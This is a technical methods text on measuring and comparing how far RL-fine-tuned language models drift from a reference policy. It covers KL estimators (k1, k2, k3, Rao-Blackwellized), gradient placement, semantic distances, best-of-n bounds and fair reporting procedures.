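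The paper's measurements suggest that its Wasserstein distance would often rank policies much as KL does. The two penalties had a correlation of 0.917 during training. The paper also reports how well the negative of each penalty correlates with BERTScore, a measure of semantic similarity between texts, to check whether the penalties reflect meaning. The correlation was 0.216 for Wasserstein and 0.173 for KL on summarization, and 0.175 and 0.017 on dialogue. Wasserstein did better on both tasks, but even its highest correlation accounts for less than 5 percent of the variation. One likely reason is that the distance compares next tokens after the same partial response, so it can account for synonyms but not for rearranged paragraphs.

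Jiang and colleagues add a different penalty to DPO, using small networks called discriminators. The discriminators learn to tell the trained model's final-layer representations from the reference model's, while the trained model learns to make the two indistinguishable. Both models process the same responses from the preference dataset, so the penalty depends on how they represent a given text, not on what they would write. Jiang and colleagues report improvements on AlpacaEval 2.0, which scores response quality, not drift. *DPO Kernels* (2025) also adds embeddings to the DPO loss, to make the learned preferences reflect meaning as well as probability.

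### Objections to a semantic axis

The choice of embedding can decide the ranking. An embedding that captures topic but not tone will let methods that change tone alter the outputs more within the same measured budget. In the Wasserstein experiments, switching the token distance from Euclidean to cosine changed the win rate over KL only from 60.8 to 64.4 percent, about the variation between repetitions. This suggests that training with the penalty is not very sensitive to the token distance, but it doesn't show that two embeddings would rank finished policies alike. Numerical settings matter too, since cutting the Sinkhorn algorithm from 10 iterations to 5 lowered the same win rate to 32.8 percent.

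Small samples also bias many of these distances upwards. Two samples from the same policy rarely contain the same responses, so their Wasserstein distance is above zero even though nothing has changed. MMD has the same problem if step 4 includes each response's similarity to itself, which is always 1. With m responses from each policy, this adds

(1 − A)/m + (1 − B)/m

to the average estimate. The bias is smaller for a policy that repeats itself, because its A is higher. With m = 10, a repetitive policy with an A of 0.9 gains 0.01 from its own term and a varied one with an A of 0.5 gains 0.05. The difference of 0.04 is as large as the whole "Certainly" effect in the table above, and it makes the less varied method look closer to the reference policy. Sampling equally from both methods does not remove it. Leaving out the self-comparisons does, although individual estimates can then be slightly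 negative.

A method that trains on a semantic distance has a built-in advantage when drift is measured by semantic distance, just as reverse-KL methods do when it is measured by reverse KL. An experimenter can reduce this advantage by measuring drift with an embedding from a different model family. Some of it will remain if the two embeddings agree on most texts, so a win for such a method is more convincing when it also holds at equal reverse KL.

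### When a semantic axis should lead

A distance between outputs should be the main axis when the budget represents change that users notice, provided that human readers judge policies at the same distance to have changed about equally. It is also the natural choice when one system's probabilities aren't available, because it can be computed from samples alone. For agents, a distance between outcomes should be the main axis if the concern is their effect on their surroundings and the experimenter can list the outcomes that matter.

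If the budget stands for exposure to reward-model error or loss of earlier abilities, a semantic distance should only supplement the probability-based measures. A response that exploits the reward model may differ from an honest one by a single false claim, which an embedding can miss. For loss of earlier abilities, there is much better evidence for KL. A large gap between the two kinds of measure is a reason to read the responses. High KL with a small semantic distance could mean a new habit of wording, as with "Certainly", or a reversed answer, as with the missing "not".

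## Estimating the drift without biasing the comparison

Reverse KL is a sum over every possible response, so experimenters can't compute it exactly for a language model and estimate it from samples instead. An error that shifts every method's estimated drift equally does little harm to a comparison, but the error often depends on how a policy has moved, which biases the comparison toward one regularizer.

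The same estimators also appear in training objectives. Training uses their gradient, which determines how the model's weights change. An estimator can have the right average and still give the wrong gradient, so it needs separate checks for measuring drift and for training.

### Three estimators of reverse KL

Sample a response from the trained policy and let r be the ratio π_ref/π of its two probabilities (not a reward). Three estimators are in common use, the last two popularized by a blog post of John Schulman's:

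- k1 = −log r, which is the same as log π/π_ref
- k2 = ½ (log r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

Reverse KL is defined as the mean of k1 under π, so averaging k1 over samples estimates it directly, although k1 can be negative for a single response. k3 adds r − 1 to k1, where r = π_ref/π. The added term normally averages to zero under π because the reference policy's probabilities sum to one, so it doesn't change the mean. It also tends to be high when k1 is low, which cancels some of the noise, and k3 is never negative. k2 is an approximation that works when the two policies are close.

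The table applies them to the earlier three-response example, using the KL-regularized and chi-squared-regularized policies that both have a reverse KL of 0.486. Each cell gives the mean, with the standard deviation for a single sample in brackets.

| Estimator | KL-regularized policy | Chi-squared-regularized policy |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.486 (1.20) | 0.486 (1.09) |
| k2 | 0.835 (1.29) | 0.711 (0.65) |
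| k3 | 0.486 (0.59) | 0.486 (0.34) |

k1 and k3 agree on the mean, but k3 needs far fewer samples here. To estimate the KL-regularized policy's drift to within 0.05 nats with 95 percent confidence takes about 2,200 samples with k1 and about 530 with k3.

k2 is too high for both policies, by 72 percent for one and 46 percent for the other, so the chi-squared-regularized policy looks 15 percent closer to the reference than its rival. That is enough to change the ranking. An experimenter who matched the policies on k2 would let the chi-squared method drift to a true reverse KL of 0.57, where its proxy reward is 0.609, above the KL-regularized policy's 0.594. At equal reverse KL it has only 0.566.

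*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports a simulation with 100 possible responses. With few samples, k2 had a smaller error than k1, but k2's error stopped shrinking as more samples were added.

### Where k3 reports too little drift

The average of r − 1 is zero only if the trained policy can still produce every response the reference policy can. If the trained policy gives some responses zero probability, samples never include them, and the average of r is the reference probability of the remaining responses. The mean of k3 is then lower than reverse KL by the reference probability of the excluded responses.

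A policy that always answers B in the three-response example has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.09), or 2.41 nats. Every sample has r = 0.09, so k3 is 0.09 − 1 + 2.41 = 1.50. The 0.91 shortfall equals the reference policy's probability of answering A or C. k3 therefore understates the drift of collapsed policies, which give nearly the same answer every time, and a regularizer that permits collapse will look more conservative than it is.

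When k3 is computed on whole responses, the shortfall cannot exceed 1 nat. But training code usually computes k3 for each token and sums the results, which also sums the shortfalls. This matters with truncated sampling, such as top-p, which removes the least likely tokens at every step. If the removed tokens hold 1 percent of the reference policy's probability on average, the sum of k3 over a 300-token response is 3 nats too low.

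k1 avoids this error only if the code uses the probabilities after truncation, rescaled to sum to 1. If it uses the model's original probabilities and the removed tokens also held 1 percent of the trained policy's probability, k1 is about 3 nats too low as well. The simplest remedy is to turn truncation off when measuring drift.

### Using the probabilities of all next tokens

k1 looks only at the tokens that the policy happened to sample, although the model computes a probability for every possible next token along the way. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use all of them. At each position in a sampled response, they compute the exact KL between the two policies' next-token distributions, and then they add up the positions:

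Σ_t KL( π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|x, y_<t) ),

where y_<t is the response up to position t. Statisticians call this technique Rao-Blackwellization: replacing a random quantity by its average, given what is already known.

If A, B and C were single tokens, this estimator would return exactly 0.486 from one sample. For longer responses, the estimate still varies between samples because the KL at each position depends on the text sampled so far. Amini and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than that of k1. The estimate is also never negative, since each term is a KL.

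They tested it on a GPT-2 model trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. They used 512 prompts, each the first few tokens of a review, and generated 4,000 responses per prompt. The table gives the mean estimate and its standard deviation for each number of responses per prompt.

| Estimator | 1 response | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
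| k3, on whole responses | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| k3 with the best weight on r − 1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The fall from 0.16 to 0.11 roughly halves the variance, so five responses per prompt with this method are about as precise as ten without it. The method needs no extra pass through either model, but the experimenter has to store the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at each position or process them immediately.

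The result for k3 is the opposite of that in the three-response example. Its standard deviation is 16 times that of k1, and its mean is too low by 0.48 nats. Amini and colleagues attribute the low mean to numerical instability in computing r. Unsampled responses would also lower the mean, since the reference policy gives much of its probability to negative reviews that the trained policy hardly ever writes. When one of these reviews is sampled, r is enormous.

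The problem grows with drift because the variance of r is the chi-squared divergence of the reference policy from the trained policy, which rises at least exponentially with forward KL. Choosing the weight on r − 1 to minimize the variance removed the bias but did not improve on k1. Computing k3 token by token keeps the ratios smaller, so that version may work better than this experiment suggests.

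The Rao-Blackwellized estimator is the best choice for the horizontal axis of a comparison when the full next-token probabilities are available. Otherwise, k1 is best. Computing k3 as well is useful because, if its average is clearly below that of k1 on the same samples, the trained policy has probably stopped producing some of what the reference policy produces.

### The gradient depends on where the code puts the estimator

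Changing the model's weights affects reverse KL through both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy gives that response. The correct gradient includes both effects.

Training code can add the estimator to the loss and differentiate it, which captures only how the estimator's value changes for each sampled response. It can instead subtract the estimator from the reward as a fixed number, which captures only how the frequency of each response changes. Whether the omitted change matters depends on the estimator.

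For k1, the gradient term that comes from differentiating the log-ratio has mean zero. Subtracting k1 from the reward therefore gives the full gradient of reverse KL, while adding it to the loss gives only noise and no regularization. Neither placement is correct for k3. Adding it to the loss gives the gradient of forward KL when the response is a single token. Subtracting it from the reward gives the gradient of reverse KL minus that of forward KL.

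*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. The β values were 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Placement | What it penalizes, for a single token | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Nothing | Unstable at some β for Qwen and at all but 0.1 for Llama |
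| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL | Stable |

The two-response example shows why using k3 in the reward is dangerous. When training raises the rare response's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the penalty, which is reverse KL minus forward KL, is only 0.085. At 0.9 the two divergences are equal, so the penalty is zero. At 0.99 the penalty is −1.60, which rewards the policy for abandoning the common response. Shah and colleagues suggest that the high bias and variance of this gradient explain the collapse.

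Of the two stable placements, k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, relative accuracy gains over the other placement on mathematics tests averaged 6.2 percent for Qwen and 15.9 percent for Llama. On college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which neither model had trained on, the gains were 19.1 and 3.7 percent.

These comparisons hold β equal, but not drift. Lower β gave better results with both placements, so k1 in the reward may have performed better partly because it regularized less. Measurements on the Qwen runs are consistent with this, since forward KL from the reference policy stayed lower with k3 in the loss, but Shah and colleagues say that these measurements do not directly explain the difference in performance. The experiment is strong evidence that the placements behave differently, but it doesn't show which one performs better at a given drift.

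Their other experiments support the ranking of placements by stability. In asynchronous training, where the model learns from responses that its earlier versions wrote, none of the four placements gives an exact gradient. Even so, at β = 0.005, training on an arithmetic puzzle stayed stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but not with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty.

Using an estimator in both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient. Shah and colleagues tried this with k1 and with k3 at β = 0.1, and both versions outperformed k3 in the loss alone.

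k2 is the reverse of k3: a poor measure of drift but a good loss. Its derivative is the log-ratio times the gradient of log π, which averages to the gradient of reverse KL for a single token or for a response treated as one unit. An experimenter can therefore train with k2 in the loss, as long as the plotted drift comes from another estimator.

### When a reverse-KL method penalizes something else

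k3 in the loss is a common choice because GRPO popularized it. A paper may therefore describe its baseline as regularized by reverse KL when the code penalizes something closer to forward KL.

This is harder to notice because two papers use conflicting names for the same divergence. Tang and Munos write that differentiating k3 incidentally minimizes the *reverse* KL, while Shah and colleagues write that it minimizes the *forward* KL for each token.

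| Quantity | Shah and colleagues | Tang and Munos | Amini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref) | Reverse KL | KL | KL(p‖q) |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | Forward KL | Reverse KL | KL(q‖p) |
| k1 | K1, or naïve | Vanilla | Monte Carlo |
| k3 | K3, or Schulman | Variance-reduced | Control variate with α = 1 |

The safest way to read these papers is to ignore the measure's name and check which policy comes first in the formula, or which policy the average is over.

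In the three-response example, the difference between the penalties is large. With a forward-KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to π_ref/(λ − reward), where λ is a constant that depends on β. The table compares this policy with the other two optima at a reverse KL of 0.486.

| Penalty | Probabilities of A, B, C | Proxy reward | Gold reward if C is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (k1 in the reward) | 0.563, 0.281, 0.156 | 0.594 | 0.281 |
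| Chi-squared | 0.517, 0.400, 0.083 | 0.566 | 0.400 |
| Forward KL (k3 in the loss) | 0.661, 0.128, 0.211 | 0.550 | 0.128 |

If the baseline uses k3 in the loss, the chi-squared method also beats it on proxy reward, although no method can beat an exactly optimized reverse-KL penalty on proxy reward at equal reverse KL. If C exploits the reward model, the baseline earns less than half the gold reward that an actual reverse-KL penalty would have earned. The chi-squared method's lead would then be weak evidence about reverse KL as a regularizer. Comparing the methods at equal β would be even worse, because at the β of 0.62 used for the reverse-KL policy, the forward-KL policy drifts to 2.44 nats.

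In language models, the difference appears mainly at large drifts. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001. Training with k3 in the loss and training with the correct token-level gradient produced similar curves of reward against reverse KL, and the two curves were also similar at other values of β. Tang and Munos suggest that drift was small enough for the two directions of KL to be nearly equal.

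They then started far from the reference, training the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing KL alone. The correct gradient steadily reduced reverse KL, while putting k3 in the loss reduced it only slightly. A mislabeled baseline is therefore a minor concern at the low-drift end of a frontier plot but a serious one when drift is high.

Even a correct gradient of each token's own KL is incomplete as a gradient of the KL over a whole response. Suppose two opening words are equally likely under both policies, but one leads to text on which the policies differ by 5 nats. A penalty on each token's own KL does not discourage that opening. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the missing part in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. The penalty on a token should include the log-ratios of all the tokens that follow it. In the imitation experiment, gradients that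 accounted for these later tokens reduced KL faster than the best token-level version.

Yao and colleagues also point out that moving the KL penalty into the reward causes a problem in GRPO, which divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation. This rescales the penalty by an amount that varies between prompts, so they add the penalty after dividing. Shah and colleagues recommend putting k1 in the reward, but their main experiments used RLOO, which subtracts an average from the rewards without dividing by the standard deviation. Their advice doesn't apply to GRPO unless the penalty is added after the division.

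Noise in the gradient matters even when the gradient is correct. Amini and colleagues trained 36 models with a reverse KL penalty, 18 using a Rao-Blackwellized gradient and 18 using the ordinary one, with β varied from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models on the combined frontier of reward against KL, 76 percent came from the Rao-Blackwellized group, and below 5 nats the share was 95 percent. Someone comparing two regularizers should use the same kind of gradient estimator for both, because a difference this large could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the penalty.

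### Best-of-n drifts less than its formula says

Many papers treat the formula for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, as its exact reverse KL. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their description of best-of-n leads to a short argument:

1. Arrange all responses by reward along a line from 0 to 1, and give each a segment as long as its reference probability. Sampling from the reference policy is then the same as picking a random point on the line and returning the response whose segment contains it.
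2. Best-of-n picks n random points and keeps the highest. The probability density of the highest point u is n·uⁿ⁻¹.
3. The KL of this density from the uniform one is ∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n.
4. The user sees the response, not the point. Replacing a point by its segment discards information, and that can never increase a KL. The policy's reverse KL is therefore at most the value in step 3.

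Little information is lost if every segment is tiny, but a lot is lost if some are long. With two equally likely responses, best-of-n can at most give the better one every time, for a reverse KL of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, yet the formula keeps rising with n.

| n | Formula | True value, two equally likely responses | True value, three-response example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.69 | 3.14 |
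| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 4.60 |

Beirami and colleagues also show that if no response has a reference probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. When δ is one in a billion, this bound is 0.002 nats at n = 1,000, but about 7 nats at n = 60,000, which is too large to be useful. The bound is usually small for long, open-ended answers at moderate n, but not for short factual ones. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the formula was already loose at an n of about 20 for the prompt "What is the capital of France?"

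The error makes best-of-n look worse than it is by plotting it at too high a KL. It therefore doesn't undermine Gao and colleagues' finding that best-of-n uses less KL than PPO, but it could undermine a claim that some regularizer beats best-of-n at equal KL, especially if the prompts have short answers.

For a closer value, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the reference probability ε of the response that best-of-n selects. With q = (1 − ε)ⁿ, the probability that n samples all miss that response, it is

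q·[log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − q)·log[(1 − q)/ε].

When ε is tiny, q is close to 1 and the estimator returns the usual formula. When n is large enough to make q negligible, it returns log(1/ε), which is 0.69 for the two equally likely responses. It never exceeds the usual formula. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests suggest that its average is an upper bound on the true KL, but nobody has proved this. The estimator can be noisy when a rare response has the highest reward, because ε then depends heavily on whether that response was among the n samples.

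### A checklist for measuring drift

1. Sample new responses from each saved policy. Responses from the preference dataset don't estimate reverse KL. In the three-response example, k1 averages −0.29 for the KL-regularized policy and −0.34 for the chi-squared-regularized one when the responses come from the reference policy. Training logs aren't a substitute either. Amini and colleagues show that the usual estimate in open-source PPO libraries leaves out the KL between the current policy and the slightly older one that generated the batch, so it understates drift most for methods that take large steps.

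2. Use the same temperature for every method, and compute both policies' probabilities at that temperature. In the two-response example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 for both policies raises reverse KL from 0.31 to 0.75 nats without any further training. Leave truncation off.

3. Add up the log-ratios, or the exact KLs, over all the tokens of a response before averaging over responses. Per-token averages reward long answers. A policy with 200-token answers and 0.05 nats per token has drifted 10 nats, and one with 400-token answers and 0.03 nats per token has drifted 12, though its per-token average is lower.

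4. Give every method the same prompts, which none of them trained on, with the same number of responses per prompt and the same limit on length. Drift varies between prompts, so different prompt sets can create a gap by themselves.

5. Report the average response length beside the drift, along with the share of responses that hit the length limit. Readers can then see whether a method drifted further per token or simply wrote more.

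6. Name the estimator behind the plotted values and use it for all methods. For each training run, also state which estimator the code used as a penalty and whether it was in the reward or the loss. For best-of-n, label the usual formula as an upper bound.

7. Give a confidence interval for drift as well as for reward. Resample whole prompts with all their responses, because responses to the same prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. When two methods share prompts, compute the interval for the difference in their drift directly. In the film-review experiment, one response to each of 512 prompts left an uncertainty of about ±0.3 nats with k1 and ±0.2 with the Rao-Blackwellized estimator, before counting any variation from the choice of prompts. Two policies whose measured drifts differ by less than that may not be in the order the plot suggests.

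## Running the comparison and reporting it

A comparison that measures drift well can still go wrong if researchers wait until they have seen the results to choose which axis to show, which checkpoints to keep and which method to retune. The procedure below settles most of these choices in advance.

1. Write down the claim before training, including the gold reward, the primary axis and the budgets. For example: "At 5 and 10 nats of reverse KL, the chi-squared method earns more gold reward than the KL method." What the budget stands for decides the primary axis. List the other axes as secondary.
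2. Tune every method with the same number of trial runs and the same rule for picking the best one.
3. Train each method at five or more values of β, with several random seeds, and save checkpoints.
4. Measure every saved policy on all the chosen axes, and record its proxy and gold reward on the same held-out prompts.
5. On each axis, find the range of drift that both methods cover. Drop any budget outside it.
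6. Interpolate each method's gold reward at the budgets.
7. Compute confidence intervals for the differences by resampling both prompts and seeds.
8. Report the result on every axis, with the unprocessed values for each policy.

Choosing the axis after seeing the results makes a false win more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. Without a correction for multiple tests, at least one pair appeared to differ in 19 percent of the simulations, although each test had a 5 percent error rate. Three axes with two budgets each also make six tests, though the exact risk depends on how closely the axes agree.

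Tuning one method more than another has a similar effect. If the settings make no difference and final rewards vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 20 runs will be about 0.09 above the average, and the best of 5 about 0.06. A fair way to pick the best run is by the method's own objective, proxy reward minus the penalty, which needs no gold labels.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) instead searches many settings for PPO and GRPO and shows the runs with the best trade-off between reward and KL. This suits the paper's aim of showing that even the best runs fall short of a theoretical limit. When comparing two methods, though, this approach would favor the one with the longer search.

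### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A KL method and a chi-squared method each have five policies, from the strongest penalty to the weakest. The axes are reverse KL in nats and the semantic distance MMD².

| Strength | KL method: reverse KL | MMD² | Gold reward | Chi-squared method: reverse KL | MMD² | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
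| 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.18 | 1.25 | 9 | 0.13 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.30 | 1.45 | 13 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 18 | 0.30 | 1.38 |

Both methods cover 3 to 16 nats and an MMD² of 0.05 to 0.30, so budgets of 5 and 10 nats and MMD² budgets of 0.10 and 0.20 are all usable. The 5-nat budget falls a third of the way from the KL method's second policy to its third, so the interpolated gold reward is 0.95 + ⅓ × 0.30 = 1.05. For the chi-squared method, the same budget falls two thirds of the way from the first policy to the second, which gives 0.70 + ⅔ × 0.30 = 0.90.

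| Budget | KL method | Chi-squared method | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 1.05 | 0.90 | KL method, by 0.15 |
| 10 nats | 1.40 | 1.29 | KL method, by 0.11 |
| MMD² of 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.10 | Chi-squared method, by 0.15 |
| MMD² of 0.20 | 1.28 | 1.41 | Chi-squared method, by 0.13 |

The KL method wins at both budgets when drift is measured by reverse KL and loses at both when it is measured by semantic distance. This could happen if more of the chi-squared method's KL came from small changes of wording, which have little effect on an embedding.

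### How an error in drift becomes an error in reward

If the experimenter understates a method's drift, its whole curve moves to the left, and its interpolated reward changes by approximately

slope of the curve × error in drift.

At 5 nats, the KL method's reward rises by 0.10 per nat. An error of 0.3 nats, about the uncertainty in the film-review experiment with one response per prompt, therefore changes the method's reward by 0.03, which is small compared with the lead of 0.15.

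A bias that affects only one method is more dangerous than one that affects both. Truncated sampling can understate drift by 3 nats in a 300-token response. If it did so only for the chi-squared method, that method's 13-nat policy, with a reward of 1.41, would be measured at 10 nats. The KL method would then appear to trail by 0.01 in reward instead of leading by 0.11.

Drift errors matter most at low drift, where the reward curves are steep. If gold reward grows with the square root of KL, the slope at 1 nat is about three times the slope at 10. At the peak, the slope is zero, so small errors have almost no effect. Dividing a method's lead by the slope gives the drift error that would erase the lead. At 5 nats, the KL method has a lead of 0.15 and a slope of 0.10 per nat, so an error of 1.5 nats would erase its lead.

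### Separate runs or checkpoints of one run

A single run with a weak penalty also passes through every level of drift and uses a fifth of the compute of five runs, but its early checkpoints contain little information about the regularizer. Smooth divergences are flat at the reference policy, so the penalty has almost no gradient while the policy is close to it. The reward and the optimizer determine the early path, and two regularizers can look alike there. Separate runs do measure the regularizer's effect at low drift, because a strong penalty holds the policy there until reward and penalty balance.

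Separate runs take a lot of compute. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, one run with a 1-billion-parameter model took about five hours on four A100 GPUs. At that rate, comparing two methods at five strengths, with three seeds at each strength, would take about 600 GPU-hours. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* reports that limited compute ruled out many repeats, which would have reduced the noise in its curves.

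Checkpoints are still useful for seeing whether each run has settled. For a reverse-KL penalty, there is also an exact test. At the optimum, log(π/π_ref) equals r/β minus a constant for each prompt. Subtracting the average of this equation under the reference policy from its average under the trained policy gives an identity that Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove:

proxy gain = β · [ KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π) ].

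In the earlier three-response example, the KL-regularized policy had a proxy gain of 0.48, and the right-hand side is 0.62 × (0.486 + 0.292), which is also 0.48. If the two sides differ widely for a trained policy, training stopped short of the optimum, but agreement doesn't prove that training reached it.

If some checkpoints lie above the final policies on the plot, experimenters can include them as long as they apply the same rule to both methods. Taking the best of many checkpoints for one method and only the final policies for the other would repeat the problem of unequal tuning.

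### Average drift or drift on each prompt

There are two ways to define a KL budget over many prompts. Aouad and colleagues limit the average KL over prompts, so a policy can drift far on one prompt if it drifts little on others. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, set a limit for each prompt separately.

The difference is large when the policy can gain more reward on some prompts than on others. Suppose the proxy reward is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 3 on another. A KL penalty with a single β then makes the policy drift nine times as far on the second prompt.

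| Drift on the two prompts | Proxy gains | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 nats, from a single β | 1.41 and 12.73 | 7.07 |
| 5 and 5 nats, from a limit per prompt | 3.16 and 9.49 | 6.32 |

Both policies have an average drift of 5 nats. Most training code uses one β for all prompts, so the average is the natural budget. A per-prompt limit makes sense when the claim is about the worst-affected users. In either case, reporting the median and 90th percentile of drift across prompts lets readers see whether one method concentrates its changes on a few prompts.

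### Interpolation or a fitted curve

Besides being simple, straight-line interpolation gives a reward that the method can reach within the drift budget, if the developer may mix policies. To mix them, the developer answers each request with one of the two neighboring policies, chosen at random. The mixture's expected gold reward is a weighted average of the two policies' rewards, so it lies on the line between them. Its drift is at most the drift on the line, because f-divergences and MMD² are convex.

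Fitting a curve uses all the points and smooths out noise, but it assumes a shape, and five points are too few to test that assumption. Even with ten points per curve, Aouad and colleagues could not distinguish a logarithm from the square root of a logarithm for their smallest proxy. If the true curves of two methods bend differently, fitting the same formula to both can create a gap or hide one. When the points are too noisy to interpolate, running more seeds is better than fitting a smoother curve. An experimenter who fits a curve should plot the points with it.

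### Intervals from prompts and seeds

Resampling whole prompts, as recommended for drift, also gives intervals for the interpolated rewards. Each repetition draws prompts at random with replacement, recomputes the drift and gold reward of every policy, interpolates again, and records the difference between the methods. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the differences form the interval. This interval includes random error in drift because each repetition recomputes drift.

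Both methods need to be tested on the same sample of prompts, because some prompts are hard for every policy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the paired differences with their standard errors. It also gives a formula for the smallest difference an evaluation can reliably detect, which is worth calculating before training. When Mandujano Reyes compared six real models on 1,497 questions, a statistical model that accounted for individual questions lowered the standard error of a difference from 0.0157 to 0.0130. Reaching the same precision without this adjustment would have taken about 46% more questions.

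Resampling prompts measures only the uncertainty about these particular policies. To support a claim about the methods, the interval must also include the variation between training runs. The simplest approach is to repeat the whole sweep with each seed and calculate one difference per seed. With three seeds, a 95 percent t-interval extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean difference, and with five seeds only 1.2. Seeds can also be resampled along with the prompts, but with three seeds this underestimates the variance between seeds by a third on average.

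Comparisons of several regularizers need a correction for the number of pairs. In Mandujano Reyes' comparison of real models, five of the 15 differences were significant when tested individually, but only three after correction. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such analyses, includes a similar example from a public comparison of several models, where a third of the gaps between adjacent ranks were not significant after correction.

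### Peak gold reward

In the worked example, the highest gold reward is 1.45 for the KL method and 1.41 for the chi-squared method. These peaks are the same whichever drift measure is on the axis, because each is the maximum gold reward over a set of policies and is calculated without using drift.

Peak height is therefore useful to report alongside the matched comparison, especially when the drift measures rank the methods differently. It measures how good a policy each method can produce if drift doesn't matter and training stops at the best point.

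Three precautions apply:

- The sweep has to pass the peak. Both methods in the example do, because gold reward is lower at the weakest penalty than at the one before it. If gold reward is still rising at the weakest penalty, the experimenter has found only a lower bound.
- The peak should come from measured policies, since the peak of a fitted curve does depend on the axis. A parabola through the KL method's last three points peaks at 1.47 on reverse KL and at 1.49 on MMD².
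- The highest of several noisy measurements is too high on average. An experimenter can remove the part of this bias that comes from the choice of prompts by picking the peak policy on half the prompts and measuring its gold reward on the other half.

The main drawback is that finding the peak requires gold labels, and a developer who trains on a proxy reward usually has no gold reward model to provide them. Peak height therefore describes a best case that developers may not reach in practice. It helps to also report the range of β over which gold reward stays close to its maximum, because a narrow peak is easier to miss.

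### A check before training

An experimenter can learn whether the choice of axis is likely to matter before training any policy. For each of 128 prompts, Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses from the reference policy at a temperature of 1, without truncation, and scored them with the proxy and gold reward models. They then imitated KL-regularized training by giving high-scoring responses more weight. With N responses to a prompt, proxy rewards r_i and penalty coefficient β, the weights are

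w_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β).

The reference policy gives each response in the pool a weight of 1/N. Reverse KL on the pool is therefore exactly Σ w_i log(N·w_i), and the expected gold reward is the weighted average of the gold scores.

The same pool can imitate a chi-squared penalty. The weights that maximize proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence are

w_i = max(0, r_i − ν) / (2βN),

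where ν is the number that makes them sum to 1. To find it, sort the responses by proxy reward and try keeping the k highest, with S_k as the sum of their rewards. This gives ν = (S_k − 2βN)/k, and the right k is the one for which ν lies below every kept reward and at or above every dropped one. For a pool of four responses with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a β of 0.5, the best three remain, ν is 0.67, and the weights are 0, 0.08, 0.33 and 0.58. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses a chi-squared-regularized policy of this kind to choose responses when a model is already in use, and gives a fast algorithm for the constant.

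Chi-squared divergence on the pool is N·Σ w_i² − 1. Varying β for both kinds of weights gives two complete frontiers on each axis. Because the weights are exact optima, each penalty gives the higher proxy reward when drift is measured by its own divergence, so only the gold rewards are informative. If the chi-squared weights give more gold reward at equal reverse KL, the reward model probably overrates the responses it scores highest.

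The pool has four limits.

Drift measured as reverse KL on the pool cannot exceed ln 8,192, or about 9.0 nats, which it reaches when one response has all the weight. The 10-nat budget in the worked example is therefore impossible to reach. Prompts with widely varying rewards hit the cap earlier. In the two-prompt example, one prompt is already at 9 nats when the average is 5. Phan and colleagues prove that KL from exponential weights exceeds the true value by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on average, but there is no such limit on how far it can fall below the true value. They also cite an earlier result that reweighting needs roughly exp(KL) samples. At 6 nats that is about 400 samples, and the pool is 20 times larger, so 6 nats is a sensible upper limit for trusting it. Their proof doesn't cover the chi-squared weights, which can be zero and depend on a constant estimated from the pool.

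Chi-squared divergence computed on the pool is exact for the pool but can be far too low for the policy the pool approximates. It cannot exceed 8,191 on the pool, while the policy's true value is already about 22,000 at a reverse KL of 5 nats if log-ratios are normally distributed.

The pool of reference-policy responses can miss overoptimization that a trained policy would show, because training can find ways to exploit the reward model that the reference policy would not produce in 8,192 attempts.

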